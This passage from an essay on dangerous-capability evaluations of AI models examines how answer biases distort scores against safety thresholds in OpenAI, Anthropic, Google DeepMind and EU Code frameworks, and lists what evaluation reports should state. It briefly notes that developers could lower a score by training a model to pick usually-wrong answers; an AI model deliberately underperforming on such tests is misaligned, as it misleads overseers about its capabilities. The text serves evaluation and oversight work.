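These are strong arguments for acting on a high score when the developer has only one decision to make and little time. They are weaker arguments for a general policy, partly because false alarms add up. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which five have crossed a threshold. The test catches all five but raises 19 false alarms, so only 21% of its alarms are correct. If a control for bias removed 15 of the false alarms, 56% would be correct, and staff would have more reason to take the next alarm seriously.

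If a missed crossing is again counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a control that removed 15 false alarms but wrongly cleared even one of the five dangerous models would do more harm than good. An input-removal result should therefore prompt a better test before anyone relies on it to clear a model.

False alarms can also do more harm than the simple comparison suggests. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the highest level, Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Restrictions can keep a model from people who would use it for protection. OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

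Attackers care whether a model's answers depend on the input. A model that calls every program vulnerable may pass a test full of vulnerable programs, but if an attacker gives it 100 real programs, of which only two are vulnerable, it will flag all 100 and the attacker will learn nothing. A change in strategy that helps the model find the two would help the attacker, as would a prompt that makes a skilled but overcautious model report what it finds. Both gains should count towards the threshold, even though a changed prior or criterion caused them.

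### When an overestimate makes things less safe

Counting bias as skill errs on the side of caution when a developer compares a model with a fixed threshold. But several rules compare the developer's model with another model, and an inflated score for that other model can weaken safeguards.

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer can skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. If the earlier model scored 65%, but 10 of those points came from a preference for long options, a new model could score 65% entirely through skill and meet the condition despite knowing considerably more. The Code also requires a wide margin for measurement error and no known differences that would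 materially increase the risk, but these protections will help only if someone has looked for the bias.

The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Overestimating the public model could therefore leave a more capable model with weaker protection against theft. Google DeepMind likewise considers the added risk from releasing its own model to be low if other available models have similar capabilities and few safeguards. That reasoning fails if the other models only appear to have those capabilities.

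Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose three successive models would score 50%, 56% and 62% on skill alone, but bias adds 12 points to the first score, six to the second and nothing to the third. All three score 62%, so the developer sees no progress even though the models' skill is improving steadily. This matters for planning because Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when the rate of progress suggests its safety buffer has become too small.

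Raising an alert threshold after a false alarm can cause evaluators to miss a real capability later. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a model with a strong answer bias triggers the alert by scoring 66%. The evaluators find that the model is harmless and raise the threshold to 70%. The next model has no such bias and scores 68% through skill. That score would have triggered an alert before the change, but now it doesn't. If bias caused the false alarm, the developer should correct the test rather than change the threshold.

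### Would common thresholds help?

Anthropic's policy recommends that countries try to harmonise how they govern AI, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Its table of thresholds is partly a proposal for common rules, since it lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt at each one. METR (2025) has written an example framework based on the EU Code, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and for evaluations that meet standards of validity.

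Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for models that help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of biological weapon. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic specifies no year. For help with new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The EU Code doesn't settle these differences, because each developer defines its own risk tiers.

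A shared cut-off, such as 70% on a named test, would be easier to enforce, but it would also make response bias more important. Two models with the same knowledge could fall on opposite sides of the line because one tends to pick long options, or because one developer tried more prompts. Developers could also lower a score without removing any skill, for example by training the model to pick the kinds of answers that are usually wrong on that test. Regulators should therefore agree on the test conditions and controls before they agree on a number.

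Settling thresholds early, as CSET points out, prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The same reasoning applies to controls for bias. A developer that chooses them only after seeing a high score can keep trying controls until one lowers the score.

### What an evaluation report should state

Outside assessments mostly check whether developers tried hard enough to raise their models' scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checks eight developers' models against the EU Code's elicitation rules and records details such as flexible token limits and results over five attempts. An evaluator also needs to know whether the higher scores reflect skill.

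Developers who sign the Code must already send the EU's AI Office a description of how they elicited and scored the model, along with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to reveal most biases. If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time, all five samples will be "yes" 77% of the time. But on a test where 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a perfect model would also give five "yes" answers 17% of the time.

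The table lists the least that a report should contain before anyone counts a gain as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

| What to state | Why it matters | Does the EU Code ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger and the planned controls, both fixed before testing | The developer can't choose a convenient control afterwards | It asks for predefined risk criteria, but not for controls for bias |
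| Scores before and after elicitation on questions not used for tuning, with their number and margins of error | Chance or the choice of prompt may explain the gain | It gives sample size and statistical significance as examples of good practice |
| Both scores again with the relevant input removed, and refusals counted separately | Shows how much of the score and of the gain depends on the input | Not by name |
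| The mix of correct answers, the mix of the model's answers, and the false positive rate where there is one | Reveals a response bias | Not by name |
| The elicitation method, including any training data, and who could repeat it | Helps to separate elicitation from teaching, and shows which attackers could get the gain | It asks for the method, which must match what relevant attackers could do |
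| Scores of people or a reference model on exactly the same questions | Shows whether removing questions made the test harder | It asks for human baselines where applicable |
| The result of the same procedure on a model known to lack the skill, or on a copy trained on shuffled answers | Shows how large a false gain the procedure can produce | Not by name |

No developer can run every control on every test. Few models are known to lack a particular skill, for example, and a shuffled copy makes sense only when the elicitation involved training. When a control is left out, the report should give the reason. The developer should also be less confident that the gain is real, but the missing control should not make it easier to declare a model safe.
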